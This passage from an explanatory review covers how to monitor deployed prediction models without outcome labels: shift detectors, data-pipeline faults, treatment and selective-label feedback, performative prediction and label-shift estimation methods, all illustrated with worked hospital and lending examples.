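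| Incomes, between US states | 79.9% → 76.8% | 2% | 58% | 100% |
| Bank marketing, before and after the Lehman collapse | 90.2% → 85.9% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Hair colour in photos, pairing with sex reversed | 95.2% → 90.8% | 73% | 3% | 46% |
| **Harmful** | | | | |
| Toxic comments, without and with identity groups | 91.8% → 84.4% | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 95.3% → 86.4% | 19% | 100% | 100% |
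| Birds, usual to unusual backgrounds | 98.8% → 87.1% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Small photos, newly collected set | 79.5% → 67.0% | 100% | 99% | 68% |
| Heart disease, Cleveland to Hungary | 82.4% → 66.8% | 71% | 71% | 100% |
| Objects, photos to drawings and paintings | 99.8% → 72.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forest types, low to high ground | 90.4% → 6.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

CALD gives fewer false alarms than the MMD test but still gives many. The clearest case is diabetes readmission, where accuracy rose but CALD raised an alarm on nearly every batch. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues explain this using the error-rate formula above. CALD responds to changes anywhere in the data, while accuracy depends only on the cases the model gets wrong.

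Some of the other false alarms are more defensible. In the bank data, the error rate rose from 9.8% to 14.1%, and in the hair-colour data it nearly doubled, from 4.8% to 9.2%. These shifts count as benign because accuracy fell by slightly less than the limit of 4.8 points, but that limit depends on the number of test cases, not on how much harm the errors do. Many banks would want to know that their model was making almost 50% more errors.

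A far simpler test, which raises the alarm when the model's confidence drops, does almost as well as CALD. Averaged over the datasets in each group, it flagged 95% of harmful batches and 55% of benign ones, compared with 95% and 43% for CALD with TabICL. CALD with TabPFN did worse, at 77% and 53%. CALD also takes 3 to 8 seconds to compute per batch, while the simpler tests take less than a second.

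The theory behind CALD has a gap that the paper states openly. Its main theorem proves that the anchor loss is lower on average for shifted batches if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{B}$$

Here ε measures how similar the model's internal features are for new cases and for the anchor, γ measures how strongly the two training tasks interfere on old data, and B is a constant that limits the size of the quantities involved. The paper estimated both sides on ten benchmarks, and the condition failed on all ten, even on the forest data, where accuracy fell to 7%. The left side was never below 0.49, while the right side was never above 0.01 and was usually negative.

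The interference itself was weaker on new data in nine of the ten benchmarks, so the explanation of how CALD works may well be right. But the theorem does not guarantee that CALD would detect any of these shifts. A separate guarantee limits false alarms to 7% when nothing has changed, provided that users fix all settings in advance. This guarantee doesn't cover the results in the table, because the experimenters used known shifted data to choose the training step size for each dataset. With a fixed step size, average performance was nearly the same, though it changed a good deal on individual datasets.

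Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues also tested the impossibility argument by leaving the inputs alone and systematically swapping the labels. This cut accuracy by 52 to 98 points, but on nine of the ten datasets CALD was no better at detecting the swap than at telling two unshifted batches apart. The exception was the forest data, where the sampling had also slightly changed the inputs.

Finally, they tried raising the alarm only if the model's confidence had also dropped. In a test with TabPFN and a fixed step size, this reduced the alarm rate from 50% to 17% on benign shifts and only from 80% to 77% on harmful ones. Using the drop in confidence alone raised alarms on 24% of benign shifts and 97% of harmful ones, which many users would prefer to the results of either other rule. However, the paper warns that this check could miss a real deterioration if the model is overconfident.

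### Changed customers or a broken join

All of these methods assume that the recorded inputs are correct. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when they may be wrong. Its main example is a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service (churn). One input is each user's recent listening, which the service calculates by joining a table of users with a table of listening events. If the join fails for some users, the system records their activity as zero.

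A rise in the number of users with zero activity can therefore mean that people are listening less or that the join is broken. Leest and colleagues simulated each of these, and both together, and tried to estimate the model's F1 score without outcomes. F1 combines positive predictive value and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1. The table gives the average error of each estimate:

| Method | Behaviour change | Failed join | Both |
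|---|---|---|---|
| Assume F1 has not changed | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Importance weighting | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Optimal transport | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.36 |

Optimal transport pairs each new record with an old one so that the total difference between paired records is as small as possible. It then assigns the old record's outcome to the new one. This assumes that the records have changed but the people and their outcomes have not.

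An example shows why the two methods fail in opposite cases. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 users were active and 200 were inactive. Of the active users, 5% left, and of the inactive users, half left. The model predicts that every inactive user will leave. The records now show 500 inactive users.

| | Rightly predicted to leave | Wrongly predicted to leave | Left without warning | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
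| Before | 100 | 100 | 40 | 0.59 |
| 300 more users became inactive | 250 | 250 | 25 | 0.65 |
| The join failed for 300 active users | 115 | 385 | 25 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting gives 0.65 in both cases, because it counts each inactive user in the old data 2.5 times, as if the additional zeros came from people who were just as likely to leave. Optimal transport gives 0.36 in both cases, because it pairs 300 of the new zeros with active users and copies their low rate of leaving. The recorded inputs are identical in the two cases, so they can't be used to tell when either method is wrong. When both changes happened together in the simulation, assuming that nothing had changed worked better than either method.

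### Reproducing the fault on old data

Leest and colleagues get the missing information from the data pipeline. Many systems record whether a join succeeded, how old a stored value is, or which version of a program calculated it. If the log records that the join failed for 37.5% of users, an analyst can take the old labelled data, set activity to zero for a random 37.5% of users, and run the model again. In the small example, this gives the correct F1 of 0.36. After a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, a hospital could do the same by converting its past patients' temperatures, rerunning the alarm, and counting its errors.

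To allow for a changed population as well, they weight the old cases using only variables that the fault has not affected. If A stands for these variables, the weight is the new frequency of A divided by the old one. This assumes that users with the same A still have the same mix of other characteristics and outcomes as before. If listening data are unreliable, for example, weighting by age and country can't detect a drop in listening among people of the same age and country.

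The method covers six kinds of fault: missing fields, failed joins, outdated snapshots, delayed event data, changed conversions and updated programs. The team added simulated faults to 12 benchmark tasks and to data on churn, taxi-style trip durations and loan defaults, all with real differences between the old and new populations. For faults that caused missing data, the average errors in the estimated F1, in hundredths, were:

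| Method | 12 benchmark tasks | Churn | Loan default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 4.8 | 11.2 | 2.9 |
| Importance weighting | 4.0 | 9.9 | 3.5 |
| Optimal transport | 12.2 | 15.7 | 4.2 |
| Reproduce the fault only | 4.0 | 10.2 | 3.1 |
| Reproduce the fault and weight | 2.6 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

The combined method usually gave the closest estimates, though its average error of nearly 0.07 for churn is still large. For loan defaults, assuming no change gave the best estimate of F1, but the combined method estimated accuracy with an error of 1.5 points instead of 6.7.

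The same approach can estimate how much a repair would help. An analyst runs the model on the old data with all known faults, runs it again with one fault removed, and compares the results. Weighting for the new population made these estimates more accurate in every combination of dataset, fault type and measure.

In a 12-week illustration with the churn model, the size of a fault was often a poor guide to the estimated gain from repairing it. In week 6, a join failed for many users, but repairing it would have gained little, and correcting a table of payment types would have gained more. In week 9, the best repair was to correct a mix-up of currency units, but without weighting, the estimate showed this repair doing slight harm.

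The method also missed the most serious event, a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of users leaving almost doubled. The fall was in the original data, without any simulated fault, and Leest and colleagues could not establish its cause. It may have been a concept shift, which no weighting of the inputs could have reproduced.

In nearly all of these tests, the experimenters knew which faults were present because they had added them. When they hid some of four simultaneous faults, the estimates got worse but generally remained useful. They did not test what happens when an engineer diagnoses the wrong fault and so runs into the original problem of reproducing a change that never occurred.

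### What a few outcomes add

A few outcomes can distinguish between assumptions that no amount of unlabelled data can. When the alarm flags 34% of patients, 47% of the flagged patients are ill under covariate shift and 81% under label shift. If doctors review the charts of 50 flagged patients chosen at random, they should find about 24 ill patients under covariate shift and 40 under label shift, a difference large enough that random variation in the sample will rarely obscure it.

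Measuring the cost takes many more charts. A miss counts for more than a false alarm, so doctors also have to review unflagged patients, few of whom are ill. With 200 charts from unflagged patients under covariate shift, the estimate is 16 misses per 1,000 patients, plus or minus about 14 (two standard errors). That margin equals 140 units of cost, which is more than the tolerance of 100. Reducing it to 50 units takes about 1,600 charts. Prediction-powered monitoring can give a more precise estimate from the same number of charts by adding labels from a model.

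Outcomes can also improve methods designed to work without them. When Leest and colleagues added the true outcomes to the variables used for weighting, their estimates of how much a repair would raise accuracy improved in the benchmark tasks. The average error for missing data, for example, fell from 0.47 to 0.27 points. Their estimates of the gain in AUC did not consistently improve. Leest and colleagues used all the outcomes from the new period, so a small sample would probably help less.

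A hospital can get outcomes sooner by paying doctors to review charts, but a subscription service can't find out today whether a subscriber will renew next month. In the churn illustration, outcomes arrived 37 days late, so the service would have learned about week 8 only after week 12. Until then it had to rely on an assumption. When the outcomes arrive, the service can check that assumption by comparing its old estimates with what happened, and stop trusting a method whose estimates are repeatedly wrong.

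## Rules that alter the outcomes they are judged by

Comparing old estimates with what happened works only if the rule did not change what happened. If the streaming service sends a discount to every subscriber its model expects to leave, some of them will stay because of the discount, and those predictions will be recorded as mistakes. When a bank refuses a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Fraudsters who work out what an alarm looks for will change their methods. Waiting longer for outcomes doesn't help in these cases, because the outcomes that arrive are a biased record of the rule's errors.

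### Treatment that makes correct alarms look false

Suppose the alarm in the running example predicts an illness that doctors can prevent if they act in time. Without treatment, 80 of the 170 flagged patients would become ill. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 40 of those illnesses.

| Per 1,000 patients | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, became ill | 80 | 40 |
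| Flagged, stayed well | 90 | 130 |
| Not flagged, became ill | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged, stayed well | 810 | 810 |
| Measured predictive value | 47% | 24% |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Measured specificity | 90% | 86% |
| Measured cost | 290 | 330 |

The alarm flags the same patients as before, and 40 people who would have been ill are well, but every measure that involves flagged patients has got worse. If treatment prevented all 80 illnesses, measured predictive value and sensitivity would both be zero. Feng and colleagues point out that the more effective such an algorithm is, the faster it will seem to deteriorate.

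The right-hand column also matches an earlier example of concept shift, in which a new treatment halved the risk of everyone the alarm flags. If doctors would give the treatment anyway, the flags have become less informative. If they give it because of the alarm, switching the alarm off would bring back 40 illnesses per 1,000 patients. The outcomes are the same in both cases, so a hospital has to find out why its doctors gave the treatment.

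In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) use a simulation they first presented in 2025 to show how large the effect can be. They applied a published model that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate to the records of real patients. If the model flagged a patient whom doctors had not treated, the simulation added a treatment with some probability, and the treatment prevented the bad outcome with some probability. As both probabilities rose towards 1, the unchanged model's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, which is far worse than guessing, because most of the bad outcomes left in the data belonged to patients with low scores.

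### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

Suppose a bank uses the alarm to screen loan applications and refuses everyone it flags. Of 1,000 applicants, 830 get a loan and 20 of them default. The bank never learns that 80 of the 170 applicants it refused would have defaulted and 90 would have repaid, so it records a cost of 200 instead of 290. Its data are consistent with any predictive value from 0 to 100% and any cost from 200 to 370.

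In this problem, which researchers call selective labels, the outcome is known only for cases that received a particular decision. The hospital described earlier, which tests only flagged patients, has the same problem in reverse. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it while advising a company that made very small loans. The company's records showed whether borrowers had defaulted when its loan officers had approved loans that the new model would have refused, but there were no outcomes to check for applicants whom the officers had refused and the model would have approved.

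Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) report in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that testing a credit model only on accepted applicants makes it look better than it is. Reweighting the accepted applicants only partly helps, because some kinds of applicant never get a loan. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) likewise argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for biased samples often fail in this setting, even when the records contain everything the decision-makers knew.

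The bias can get worse if the bank retrains its model on the loans it has made. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example in which every applicant would repay. Two kinds of applicant make up 90% and 10% of the total, and the model has a single weight that gives them opposite scores. The best weight is zero, which accepts everybody. But if the bank starts with any positive weight, it lends only to the 10%. They all repay, so retraining pushes the weight up to the highest value allowed. The model then confidently rejects the other 90%, who would also have repaid, and the bank's records show no errors because they cover only the loans it made.

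Predictive policing can go wrong in a similar way. Feng and colleagues cite research in which an algorithm used recorded crime to learn where to send police. Retraining it on the new records could send officers back to the same neighbourhoods repeatedly, whatever the true crime rates were.

### People who adapt to the rule

Fraudsters and spammers have a reason to change their behaviour when a rule starts catching them. Suppose the alarm from the running example screens card payments, and half of the 80 fraudsters it catches learn to make their payments look honest. It then catches 40 frauds and misses 60. The predictive value falls from 47% to 31%, and the cost rises from 290 to 690.

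In the hospital, recorded cases among flagged patients also fell from 80 to 40, but misses stayed at 20, whereas here they triple. An operator who sees the predictive value fall should therefore look at the unflagged cases before deciding why.

Some responses to a rule do not harm it. Valdrighi and colleagues separate people who only change their recorded inputs from people who improve their situation. An applicant who pays off a debt to qualify for a loan becomes a safer borrower. This kind of change produces covariate shift, in which the same record still implies the same risk. An applicant who moves the debt into a relative's name has a better record but is as risky as before. If many people do this, a good record implies more risk than it used to, which is concept shift.

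Strategic classification is the study of how people change their inputs to get a better decision. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) treats it as a special case of performative prediction, in which a prediction influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that thinks a customer is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Predictions can also be self-defeating. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a traffic service that reports an empty road, which drivers then fill.

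### Stable rules and good rules

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the question of whether anyone can predict correctly under such conditions to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that public economic forecasts would invalidate themselves. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a correct forecast exists if the outcome changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes. On a graph of the outcome against the forecast, both on a scale from 0 to 1, an unbroken curve from the left side of the square to the right must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal.

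Perdomo and colleagues extend this idea to trained models. Let D(θ) be the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ, and let Risk(θ, D) be the model's expected loss on data from D. They define two kinds of solution:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} \text{ minimises } \text{Risk}\bigl(\theta, D(\theta_{\text{stable}})\bigr) \qquad\qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} \text{ minimises } \text{Risk}\bigl(\theta, D(\theta)\bigr)$$

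A stable model has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest loss of any model when each is measured after the population has responded to it. Retraining on current data is enough to check stability, but optimality is much harder to check because current data don't show how people would respond to a different model.

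One example is a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The probability of heads starts at 70%, and each percentage point by which the prediction exceeds 50% raises it by 0.2 points. (In the full example, a second coin does the same for tails.) A prediction of 75% is stable, because heads then comes up 75% of the time. But a prediction of 83% has a slightly lower mean squared error (0.183 against 0.188), even though heads then comes up only 77% of the time. Exaggerating reduces the error because it makes the coin more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

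A stable model can also be the worst one available. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove this with an example in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. In a simple case of it, the model has one weight θ, the data settle at z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Each retraining multiplies the weight by 0.75, so it shrinks towards zero. But the loss after the data respond is −0.25θ², which is highest at zero. Each retraining therefore lowers the loss on the latest data but raises the loss that the operator experiences once the data respond.

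Calibration doesn't protect against this either. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that predictions can be perfectly calibrated to the outcomes they cause and still explain none of the variation in those outcomes. Suppose depositors empty any bank whose published risk of failure is above 50%, stay calm if it is below 50%, and panic half the time if it is exactly 50%. A forecaster who gives every bank a 50% risk is perfectly calibrated, and no other forecast would do better on the resulting data. Forecasts of 0% and 100% would each have been exactly right and scored equally well on the usual measures of prediction, but no bank would have failed under the first and every bank would have failed under the second.

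### Accurate models that harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only patients with a good prognosis. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who benefit most.

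Suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 40 of the first group and 70 of the second survive for six months. Without it, 20 and 70 do. Using the model therefore causes 20 more deaths within six months. It also raises the model's AUC from 0.65 to 0.75, because the patients with a bad prognosis now do even worse. Anyone monitoring the AUC would conclude that the model was working better.

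What a change in AUC means depends on who got the treatment before and who gets it now:

| The model directs treatment to | Before the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | Everyone had treatment | Harm | Benefit |
| Low-risk patients | Nobody had treatment | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | Everyone had treatment | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | Nobody had treatment | Harm | Benefit |

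Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this for a model with a single yes-or-no input, when the mix of patients stays the same and only one of the two groups gets treatment afterwards. Real models are more complicated, and the researchers offer the table as a way to look for harm after the fact, not as a substitute for a proper trial. The bottom row is still a useful warning for hospitals with a new alarm and a new treatment, because a falling AUC is a sign of success in that case.

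They also prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for deciding on treatment. If its predictions are still right, either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for patients to whom the change made no difference. In the running example, flagged patients had a 47% risk before the alarm and a 24% risk once doctors acted on it, so the alarm lost its calibration because it helped patients.

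### Randomly ignoring the rule

The most reliable way to learn what would have happened without the rule is to ignore it in some randomly chosen cases. A hospital can withhold the alarm's alerts for a random sample of patients and record what happens to them. A bank can lend to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. The rule does not influence the outcomes in such a holdout, so the sequential monitors described earlier can use them as true labels.

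A hospital can estimate the predictive value of its alerts to within about 10 percentage points by withholding 100 of them. About 47 of those patients will become ill, compared with about 24 if the hospital had sent the alerts. Withholding them therefore leads to about 23 preventable illnesses, and the hospital has to withhold more alerts whenever it wants a new estimate.

Withholding alerts is easiest to defend when an alarm is new and nobody knows whether it helps. Ansari and colleagues note that withholding them becomes harder to defend once doctors rely on the alarm, because a patient without an alert may then get less attention than before the alarm existed. Feng and colleagues add that hospital quality programmes normally consider only minor variations on standard care.

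A hospital can reduce the harm by withholding alerts only for patients just above the threshold. If the threshold correctly balances the consequences of false alarms and missed cases, acting and not acting are about equally good for these patients. The results help show whether the threshold is still in the right place, but reveal little about patients with high scores.

In lending, a holdout gives loans to people who would otherwise have been refused. The lender bears most of the cost, though a default can hurt the borrower too. Data from randomly approved loans are rare because they are very costly to collect (*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, 2019). In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi and colleagues used such data from one lender to test methods for managing without them. Guessing the outcomes of refused applicants and adding them to the training data improved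 the model only modestly. Correcting the model's evaluation was more useful. The correction repeatedly draws plausible outcomes for the refused applicants from prior estimates of their risk and averages the results. Using this method to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%.

Releasing random defendants before trial to see who commits another crime would be much harder to justify. D'Amour discusses a design by Ben-Michael and colleagues that avoids this. Judges or loan officers make every decision, and chance determines only whether they see the algorithm's advice. Suppose two groups of officers each handle 1,000 similar applicants. Officers without advice refuse 170 and see 20 defaults, while officers with advice refuse 200 and see 15. The number of applicants who would default if given a loan is unknown, but it is about the same in both groups. The officers with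 advice must therefore have refused 5 more future defaulters and 25 more people who would have repaid. If a default costs ten times as much as a wrong refusal, the advice prevents losses equal to 50 wrong refusals and adds 25 wrong refusals.

This method doesn't work for an algorithm that would decide alone. If the algorithm would accept 60 applicants whom the officers refused, they might all default or all repay, a difference of 660 units. Comparing officers who differ in strictness can narrow this range, because lenient officers accept some applicants whom strict ones would refuse, and the outcomes of those loans can be observed. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest training on a cautious estimate within such a range. In their lending simulation, this worked nearly as well as knowing every outcome, but when little is known about refused applicants, the range is wide and the guarantee is weak.

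A hospital may care more about whether the alarm helps its patients than about the alarm's error rate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after the alarm is introduced is cheaper but less reliable, because other things may have changed at the same time. Ansari and colleagues point out that a lack of improvement may also mean that doctors ignore the alarm or that no good treatment exists.

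### Calculating what would have happened

Ansari and colleagues propose a method that withholds nothing. If an alarm affects patients only by prompting treatment after an alert, its original predictive value is

$$\text{PPV} = \text{measured PPV} + \frac{\text{share of all patients whose illness the alarm prevented}}{\text{share flagged}} = 0.235 + \frac{0.04}{0.17} \approx 0.47$$

Similar formulas recover the sensitivity and the specificity. The difficulty is that nobody can observe the 4%. The hospital could estimate it by subtracting the present rate of illness from the rate before the alarm, but this assumes that the underlying base rate hasn't changed, and whether it has changed is often what the hospital wants to find out.

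A hospital can estimate how much illness the alarm has prevented from the effect of the treatment. Suppose treatment lowers a patient's risk by 25 percentage points, and the alarm has raised the share of patients treated from 5% to 21%. The alarm has prevented illness in 0.25 × 0.16, or 4%, of patients. If the hospital wrongly believes that treatment lowers the risk by 35 points, it will calculate a predictive value of 56% instead of 47%. The error is smaller when the alarm changes who gets treatment more than how many do, as when intensive care is always full.

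Estimating the effect of a treatment from ordinary records is hard because doctors treat the patients they are most worried about. In Ansari and colleagues' simulations of a million patients, the corrected figures were close to the true ones. However, the simulations assumed that doctors gave no weight to information the model lacked. Real doctors notice things that never reach the record, and no test on the recorded data can rule out the resulting bias. Feng and colleagues add that a monitor needs such assumptions to hold at every moment, not just once.

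Adding treatment to the model as another input can make its predictions worse. Since sicker patients get more treatment, the model may associate treatment with higher risk and raise the predicted risk of patients whom doctors have just made safer.

### Outcomes beyond the rule's reach

Outcomes among unflagged patients remain sound evidence without a trial or a correction. The alarm doesn't lead to extra treatment for these patients, so Ansari and colleagues conclude that the share who stay well is unaffected. In the running example, 20 of 830 unflagged patients become ill (2.4%), however well the treatment works for the others. If the base rate rose to 40%, that figure would rise to 13%, and a hospital could see the change even if treatment had prevented every illness among flagged patients. But the hospital would learn nothing about false alarms, and the figure would be misleading if doctors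 could also see unflagged patients' scores or relaxed because there was no alert.

For flagged patients, the solution depends on whether the alarm detects something already present or predicts something that may still happen. If it detects an infection, a sample taken before treatment starts can show whether the flag was right, and later treatment won't change the result. But if it predicts a fall in blood pressure in the next half hour, and staff give fluids and the pressure holds, the record can't show whether the fluids prevented the fall or whether it was never going to happen.

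## Correcting for a changed base rate

A hospital can also use an alarm that detects an existing condition to estimate how common the condition is, before confirming any cases. Under label shift, the alarm's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so the share of patients it flags depends only on the base rate. If the hospital knows the sensitivity and specificity, it can calculate the base rate from the flagged share and then correct the alarm's scores.

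### From the flagged share to the base rate

Write q for the flagged share, π for the new base rate and FPR for the false positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity. Some flags fall on sick patients and the rest on healthy ones, so

$$q = \pi\cdot\text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \pi = \frac{q-\text{FPR}}{\text{sensitivity}-\text{FPR}}$$

The alarm in the running example flags 17% of patients at a base rate of 10%. If the flagged share drops to 10.7%, the new base rate is (0.107 − 0.1)/0.7, or 1%. Using the flagged share itself as the base rate would give a figure more than ten times too high. With this alarm, the flagged share overestimates the base rate when fewer than a third of patients are sick and underestimates it when more than a third are.

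Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. Its denominator is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. J is 0.7 here. It would be 1 for a perfect alarm and 0 for one that flags sick and healthy patients equally often. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the numerator.

Even without that, the numerator is hard to estimate precisely when a disease is rare. With 1,000 new patients, the estimate in this example is 1% plus or minus 2.8 points (two standard errors). In about one sample in four, the alarm flags fewer than 10% of patients and the formula gives a negative base rate. Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich (2021) point out in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* that users then have to replace the result with zero. The specificity is also an estimate. If it comes from 900 healthy patients, it adds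 another 2.8 points of uncertainty, which adding new patients doesn't reduce.

### Correcting each score

Once the hospital has a new base rate, it can adjust every score with Bayes' rule. With π₀ for the old base rate,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

An alarm trained at a base rate of 10% gives a patient a score of 0.50, or odds of 1:1. If the base rate falls to 1%, the odds of disease in the population fall from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of 11. The patient's odds therefore become 1:11, and the corrected score is 1/12, or about 0.08. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 9%, and the corrected score is just below it. The hospital would make the same decisions if it left the scores alone and raised the threshold from 9% to 52%.

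*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* splits the correction into two steps. Removing the old base rate raises the patient's score from 0.50 to a neutral 0.90, the score this patient would get if half of all patients were sick. Putting in the new base rate then lowers it to 0.08. A company that serves many hospitals could store the neutral score and let each hospital do the second step. Because the correction only changes the base rate, scores that were badly calibrated to begin with stay that way.

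### More than two classes

Suppose a classifier sorts patients into influenza, COVID-19 and neither. The first three columns of figures come from earlier patients with known diagnoses, and the last comes from new patients whose diagnoses are unknown.

| Classified as | Patients with influenza | Patients with COVID-19 | Patients with neither | All new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 70% | 20% | 5% | 16% |
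| COVID-19 | 20% | 70% | 5% | 26% |
| Neither | 10% | 10% | 90% | 58% |

Each row is an equation. The 16% in the first row, for example, must equal 70% of the influenza rate plus 20% of the COVID-19 rate plus 5% of the rest. Solving all three gives 10% influenza, 30% COVID-19 and 60% neither. In matrix form, with C for the old confusion matrix in percentages of each true class, the solution is

$$\boldsymbol{\pi} = C^{-1}\mathbf{q}$$

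Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, named this method black box shift estimation because it needs nothing from the classifier except its outputs. After submitting the paper, they learned that epidemiologists had published the estimator in 1966. Their paper added proofs of how fast it converges. In their motivating example, an X-ray classifier flags 0.1% of patients for pneumonia in the autumn, matching the true rate, and 5% in January. If it catches half of cases, the true January rate is about 10%.

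The method requires label shift, an invertible matrix, and old data that include every class in the new data. The classifier can otherwise be inaccurate, biased or uncalibrated. If it cannot tell influenza from COVID-19 at all, the first two columns are identical, and the hospital can estimate only the two diseases' combined rate. If the columns are nearly identical, small sampling errors produce large errors in the estimated base rates. Suppose the classifier labels 46% of influenza patients "influenza" and 44% "COVID-19", and labels 44% of COVID-19 patients "influenza" and 46% "COVID-19". A sampling error of 1 point in the difference between the two labels' shares then becomes an error of 50 points in the difference between the two diseases' base rates. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging such classes, or averaging the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its decisions.

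### The method of Saerens and colleagues

Counting decisions treats a patient with a score of 0.95 like one who barely passed the threshold. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, published a method in 2002 that uses the scores themselves:

1. Start with the old base rate as a guess.
2. Correct every new patient's score to the current guess with the odds formula.
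3. Take the average of the corrected scores as the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

This procedure, a case of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, searches for the base rate that makes the new data most likely. In the running example, each flagged patient has a score of 47% and each unflagged patient 2.4%. If the alarm flags 10.7% of new patients, the estimated base rate falls from 10% to 7.2%, then 5.6%, then 4.6%, and settles at 1%. It takes more than 40 rounds to get below 1.1% because two possible scores carry little information. With a full range of scores, the algorithm needed at most five rounds in simulations by Saerens and colleagues.

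The iterative method requires calibrated scores. Suppose the alarm gives unflagged patients a score of 5% when their real risk is 2.4%. On new patients from the original hospital, where nothing has changed, the iterative method gives a base rate of 20% instead of 10%. The confusion-matrix method still gives 10%, because it does not use the scores. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) shows the same weakness in simulations, where several estimators became less accurate, and their stated margins of error less reliable, as the bias in the scores grew.

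### Which method does better

Saerens and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data, training a neural network on equal numbers from each class. When the true base rate of the new data was 10%, the iterative method estimated 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method 18.1%. Judging by the network's accuracy, counting its positive decisions would also have given about 18%, so the confusion-matrix method seems to have corrected almost nothing. The likely reason is that they filled in the matrix from the training data, on which a network usually makes fewer errors than on new cases. Anyone using this method should measure the error rates on labelled cases that the classifier has not seen.

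Schumacher and colleagues ran 24 estimators on 40 datasets and found that none was best overall. For two classes, one of the best was Median Sweep, which applies the flagged-share formula at many thresholds and takes the median of the estimates. With more than two classes, the iterative method was among the best, but all methods did worse than they did with two.

More recently, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, tested how much calibration matters. They also introduced a method of their own, LEIP, which counts the classifier's most confident decisions first and then uses the running count to correct the less confident ones. The table gives errors for photographs in ten classes under a severe shift, with 2,500 labelled images for calibration. (The figures are mean squared errors in the ratio of new to old class frequency, in thousandths.)

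| Calibration of the scores | Confusion matrix | Saerens method | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.0 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| Temperature scaling with bias correction | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.1 |

Plain counting had an error of 50. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by a single number, which makes the network less confident overall but cannot correct a tendency to favour one class. The bias correction adds a constant for each class, which is enough to reverse the ranking of the methods. A hospital with well-calibrated scores should therefore use the Saerens method or LEIP, and one that doubts their calibration should use the confusion matrix.

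Better estimates of the base rates did not reliably improve the classifier. Under the most severe shift, correcting the scores slightly raised accuracy but clearly lowered the average sensitivity across classes, and under milder shifts accuracy hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such corrections are not consistently effective. But average sensitivity gives a class that has almost disappeared the same weight as one that makes up half the data, so a correction that sensibly stops predicting the rare class will look harmful. Correction did reduce the expected cost in the imaging tasks Godau and colleagues studied.

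### When specificity slips

All of these estimates depend on error rates that someone measured in the old environment. Suppose specificity has slipped from 90% to 88% without anyone noticing, perhaps because a harmless virus is giving more healthy patients a fever. At a true base rate of 1%, the alarm now flags 12.68% of patients, and the formula gives

$$\frac{0.1268-0.10}{0.80-0.10}\approx 3.8\%$$

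The hospital would think the disease is nearly four times as common as it is. It would expect 24% of its alarms to be real, when only 6% are. It would also keep using the alarm, although flagging nobody would have a lower expected loss at the true base rate.

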